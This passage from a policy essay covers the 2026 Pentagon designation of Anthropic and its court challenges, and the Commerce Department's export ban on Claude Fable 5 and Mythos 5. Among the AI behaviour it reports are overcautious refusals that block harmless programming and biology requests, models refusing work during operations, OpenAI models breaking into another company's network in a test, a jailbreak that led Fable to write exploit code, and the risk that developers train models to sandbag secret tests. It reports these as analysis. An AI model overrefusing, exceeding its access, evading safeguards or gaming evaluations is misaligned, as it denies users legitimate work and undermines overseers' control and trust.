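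Hegseth never used the Act against Anthropic, so no court has tested any of this. Alan Rozenshtein, whose article on the Act appeared during the dispute, later filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

### Pressure without seizure

A supply-chain designation hurts a company through its customers, without giving the government the company's models, weights or shares. The Pentagon told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write the ban into all its contracts with defence companies. A contractor that uses Claude in military work then risks breaking its contract.

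The threat can lead contractors to drop Claude even if the ban doesn't cover them, because an official might still hold their use of Claude against them. Suppose a contractor makes $50 million a year in profit from military work, and Claude is worth $1 million a year more to it than the next best model. The contractor should drop Claude if it thinks that keeping Claude brings more than a 2% chance of losing the military work.

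The scope of the ban was unclear from the start. Hegseth's post covered all business with Anthropic. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the formal letter applied only to Claude's use as a direct part of military contracts. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's wider ban, but he never withdrew it. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. One partner switched to a rival's model for a non-military contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

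Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026. It still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The designation evidently didn't cripple the company, though a judge's order had blocked the broadest measures since March. A smaller company that depended on military contractors might have given in.

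The $200 million agreement was worth about 0.25% of what Anthropic raised from investors. Cancelling it would have put little pressure on the company, which may be why the Pentagon went further.

### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge the designations in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
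|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts as a risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Early decision | 26 March: blocked the measures | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, two to one |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the first law was aimed at covert sabotage, and that openly insisting on contract terms was not covert sabotage. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. The government dropped that claim and argued instead that the company might secretly tamper with a future version.

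Hegseth had also skipped required steps. The law required him to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, and he didn't. A Pentagon rule required the intelligence under secretary to assess the risk, but Michael assessed it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Lin left the Pentagon free to use ordinary procedures to stop buying Claude.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses (Thayer 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). The appeals court in Washington was more receptive to this argument. The majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and held that the 2018 law does not require malice (Steptoe 2026, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority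 Under FASCSA*). It found that a model that might refuse to work during an operation was enough of a risk. The dissenting judge thought the 2018 law required the same malicious intent as the first law.

The two courts also read some of the same evidence differently. Claude had refused some questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency. Lin noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The Washington majority apparently took the refusals as a sign of what might happen in combat. According to Steptoe, the majority also relied on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. In the California record, an unnamed executive talking with a contractor questioned one use of Claude, and Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had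 no objection.

The majority's fear is understandable, but its reading of the law is very broad. Almost any software can fail, and any supplier can disagree with a customer about a contract. If the law requires neither malice nor sabotage, the Pentagon could blacklist most of its technology suppliers whenever it found them difficult.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former national security officials supported Anthropic, warning that companies would stop building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation. The docket on Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists more than a dozen outside briefs for Anthropic, including one from employees of OpenAI and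 Google, and only one for the government, from Thayer.

The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question broad enough for the full court, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for such a forecast. No decision on the petition had been reported by 4 December, and the designation under the 2018 law remained in force.

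The Pentagon has not softened its position. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, according to remarks reposted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development. The emails in the California case show a much narrower disagreement, over the two limits. Other parts of the government had become more interested in Anthropic's products. In April the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws.

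### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. The contract allowed use for all lawful purposes but referred to existing laws and policies on surveillance and human control of weapons. A few days later, after criticism, OpenAI added that the Pentagon would not intentionally use its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, and that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

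Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. The safeguards do depend heavily on how the government interprets the law. But OpenAI also said its models would run only in the cloud, with safety software under its control. That would give OpenAI more practical ability to interfere with military use than Anthropic had, which makes it harder to believe that the Pentagon singled out Anthropic because it feared interference.

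Sam Altman said he opposed the designation of Anthropic. Answering questions on X that weekend, he said he had long thought it might be better if AGI were a government project, but that nationalisation didn't seem very likely on the current path. In early March, Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the military, told a conference that AI companies should expect the government to nationalise their technology if they destroyed white-collar jobs and also refused to help the military.

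Both men had something to gain from close relations with the Pentagon, and neither was describing a plan that officials had announced. The government's response to Anthropic was closer to the opposite of nationalisation, since it tried to stop using the company's product. It could do that because OpenAI was willing to be its supplier instead. If only one company had had a good enough model, the government would have been much more tempted to use the Defense Production Act.

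### DuPont and the universities in 1942

DuPont and the universities accepted Army direction of the bomb project and claimed no say over how the government would use the result. The University of California signed the contract for Los Alamos before the Army would tell its officials what the laboratory was for. DuPont's executives doubted that the plutonium plants would work and did not want to go into the atomic business, but they took the job when General Groves told them how much the plants mattered to the war.

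The Second World War explains much of this, but probably not all, because the United States was also fighting in 2026, against Iran. The Washington court cited that conflict in April when it refused to suspend the designation. Anthropic also had more to protect than DuPont and could afford to lose the Pentagon's business, because Claude had thousands of customers while DuPont's plants had only one.

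Some of the bomb's makers eventually asked for limits. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had first made the surrender terms public and Japan had refused them. No contract gave them a say in how the bomb was used. Groves held on to the petition until the beginning of August, and Truman probably did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

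## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, less than four months after the Pentagon's ultimatum, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the ban eighteen days later. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the ban the first known case in which the United States used export law to restrict a particular leading AI model for security reasons.

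### From release to recall

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable was open to the public and had strong protections against misuse, especially hacking. Mythos had fewer protections, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who used it to defend software against attack.

The department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report republished by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company had roughly 90 minutes to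 comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

Checking the nationality of its own customers would not have been enough for Anthropic to comply. Many companies build Claude into their software, and Greenberg Traurig's lawyers warned that a foreign employee who used such a tool might count as a foreign user of the model. If a Canadian analyst at a New York bank used one, Anthropic could have been in breach. Anthropic left its older models running. That evening it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it would obey the order but believed it was a misunderstanding.

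Talks continued daily. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos again. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that he exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that he kept the right to change the requirements if circumstances changed. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable, which had stayed off the market until then, went back on sale the next day.

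### How serious was the bypass?

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that also sells access to its models. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that got past Fable's safeguards. Fable then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Most of the public evidence about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company gave the same problems to weaker models, several of them, including a Chinese open-weight model, found the same flaws. All the models it tested, even the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed only routine defensive work that Fable's safeguards had blocked as a precaution. According to Spencer Fane, more than 80 security executives signed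 an open letter calling the threat overstated.

Government officials said much less. Lutnick's letter mentioned a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He didn't explain what those services might do with them. At a House hearing in July, members questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, about the order and about a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had complained to the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler replied, in testimony reported by S&P Global (2026). He said the government had evaluated the risk of spreading the model, and that this was the job of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards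 and Innovation.

Anthropic says that researchers at that centre tested Fable's safeguards before and after the company improved them, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards on a product the department had taken off the market.

But Anthropic's comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, so it can't show what the same trick would have got out of Fable on harder targets. Anthropic itself described the underlying model as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. An official who had just learned that the safeguards could fail might reasonably have wanted a few days to find out how badly. It is harder to justify a worldwide ban lasting more than two weeks, or a letter that didn't tell the company what to fix. Anthropic said officials had at first described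 the evidence only verbally.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks users' requests and the model's answers and blocks anything that looks dangerous. It stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked request to an older model. An attacker can try again, and if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 69 attempts would give about a 50% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5). But repeated attempts would probably attract attention, and Anthropic says the answers that do get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

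The extra caution inconvenienced ordinary users. If one request in 100,000 is harmful and a classifier wrongly blocks one harmless request in 1,000, it will block about 100 harmless requests for every harmful one. These numbers are illustrative, but Anthropic admitted that the new classifier would interrupt more routine programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter account, reports that some users found basic biology questions blocked as well.

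The commitments about future models probably mattered more to the government than the fix. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with officials on standards for releasing present and future models, and report malicious activity. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments.

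Anthropic's own list was more specific. The company promised government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, help from its engineers, and a large amount of computing power for tests and research. Some of this wasn't new, since Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years. The US government had even helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, but that hadn't protected Anthropic from the order.

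The company also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily people can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score very low on the first measure. If the government had accepted such a scale before June, Lutnick would at least have had to explain where he thought the finding belonged on it.

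### The legal basis

Export law lets the Commerce Department require a licence for sending certain civilian goods, software and technology abroad. Under the department's deemed export rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. If an engineer in California shows a controlled design to an Indian colleague, the law treats that as an export to India. The rule doesn't apply when the recipient is a US permanent resident.

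The department usually publishes lists of what needs a licence. It can also privately tell a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, had not reviewed this letter. Kessler told the House committee that such letters don't need their approval.

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia, but he applied it to Britons and Canadians too. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the fear of foreign intelligence services had some basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but they knew of no precedent for a worldwide ban on these grounds.

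It is also doubtful that letting someone use a model exports anything. The user sends text and gets text back, while the weights stay on the company's computers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau had advised companies that using software remotely was not an export if they didn't hand over the technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked it.

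Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers that the government could argue in reply that access might gradually give away the technology through distillation. It objects that the deemed export rule excludes a program's machine-readable object code, even though a skilled programmer can laboriously work out the source code from it. The government's reply deserves a bit more credit, because Anthropic had itself accused Chinese developers of distilling Claude on a large scale. Distillation takes a huge number of questions, though, so the risk might justify limits on suspicious bulk use but is a poor reason to cut off a Canadian lawyer who asks a few questions a day.

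Rozenshtein has suggested another approach, treating an individual answer as controlled technology if it contains information needed to make a controlled item. That could work for some answers, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole. The government had its strongest case for restricting access by Anthropic's foreign engineers, since anyone who can open the weights has access to the technology itself. Losing those engineers for long would also have done the company the most damage.

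Members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask about his authority. Five days later, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the order. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after that, which probably left the court with little to decide. The government had also backed down before a final ruling in the cases over Howard Morland's article and Daniel Bernstein's encryption program. The limits of its power over technical information are therefore nearly as unclear as in 1979.

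### Executive Order 14409

President Trump had promised something milder only ten days before the letter to Anthropic. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to set up a voluntary system for models with advanced hacking abilities:

- The NSA and other agencies develop classified tests, and the NSA's director decides which models are dangerous enough to be "covered frontier models".
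- A developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other outsiders get it.
- The developer and the government together choose the "trusted partners" who may use the model early.

Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised a compulsory licence for new models. This means only that the order creates no new licensing power. Another clause preserves whatever powers the agencies already have, and Lutnick used one of them.

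At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer cooperate. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer may still refuse to take part, but it now has to consider that the government could stop it from selling the model. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) had warned that the voluntary arrangements could become expectations that companies had to meet in practice.

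OpenAI was the next company to release a major model. On 26 June, while Fable was still off the market, it gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had asked for this. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes the customers as government-approved. OpenAI called the limit temporary and released the model more widely in July.

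No public order forced OpenAI to do any of this, and it may have wanted to look more cooperative than Anthropic. But it had just seen its main competitor lose its newest product for two weeks, so it is hard to tell whether the review was voluntary.

### An unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary system. The White House discussed the result with OpenAI and Anthropic but decided not to publish it, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. The columnist thought there was little to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. He thought the useful part was that the government learns early what new models can do. Politico reported that the reviews would cover only the most capable American models.

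In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls this a "de facto" licensing system and asks which models it covers, who has seen the rules, and whether a developer may still share a model with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute helped test Fable before the launch.

The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret. A developer that knew them could train its model to do badly on them, and a rival state could learn which abilities American officials fear. Neither risk justifies hiding the procedure, the deadlines or the way to appeal. Congress, by contrast, made atomic information secret through a published law.

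In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch its mistakes. She also points out that there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. She wants government-funded research centres to check the tests and the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish the criteria. The checks would take time, but these centres already have secure buildings and staff who do this kind of work.

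Five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) complained in August that unpredictable restrictions would drive customers to Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese developer's share price had roughly doubled after the June order, but this is weak evidence because other news may have moved the price. They gave a better example from July, when OpenAI models broke into another company's network during a test. That company had to use a Chinese model for its investigation because American models refused too many requests. But the refusals came from the models' safeguards, which the deal with Anthropic had made stricter, not from a ban on access.

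Even a ban with clear rules would lose its value within months if open Chinese models stay as close behind on cybersecurity as they are now.

### Control over access

The June order used one of the five forms of state control, the power to decide who may have access. The Commerce Department stopped Anthropic from supplying a model, whereas the Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply one. The government took no shares, and it didn't classify Anthropic's research the way it had classified atomic research as Restricted Data. But the agreement that ended the ban gave officials some influence over future releases, which is a mild form of directing the work.

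Control over access is attractive to a government because it takes little money or effort. Lutnick didn't need to win a vote in Congress, compensate the owners or recruit engineers, and Anthropic and its customers bore nearly all of the burden. The government can also exempt itself. A week before the ban, Trump had told the security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

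A ban on users does little to control what happens inside a company. Anthropic could keep training models, and the order didn't require it to protect the weights better against hackers. The order also wouldn't have prevented the break-in that the senators described, since OpenAI's models escaped during an internal test. A government that fears losing control of AI would have to oversee development well before the 30 days in which it may examine a finished model.

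### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and the chief executives of several leading technology companies announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised strong internal controls, outside auditors, board supervision and attention to cyber and biological risks. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it. In *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, Steinbock (2026) argues that it therefore means little and may even encourage irresponsibility. Outside auditors might still find problems a company had missed, but the accord gives them no power to stop a release.

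Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It is a task force and will not do AI research, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Clayton is a lawyer who used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission. The other leaders include Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon.

The force has 120 days, until around 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and what the government should do about them. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* cites a Wall Street Journal account of the force's charter, under which Clayton's group is to review how companies report hacks and other incidents and recommend better responses using the government's existing powers. More letters like Lutnick's therefore seem likelier than a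 new law. Clayton told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", so he is unlikely to recommend anything that would slow American companies much.

Another proposal would have the government do far more. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) calls for official AI hazard levels, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each would come with required safeguards. Examiners would work inside AI companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear power plants, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties. The proposal, which is not law, would leave the companies in private ownership.

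The nuclear model will be hard to copy. The Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold and how far an accident could spread it. Officials can measure the material, but they have no comparable quantity to measure in an AI model. Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so a scale based on the weights would put them at the same level despite Fable's safeguards. A scale that counted the safeguards would have to change whenever someone found a serious way around them. Examiners inside the company could help by testing a reported jailbreak with its engineers before anyone decided to take the model off the market.
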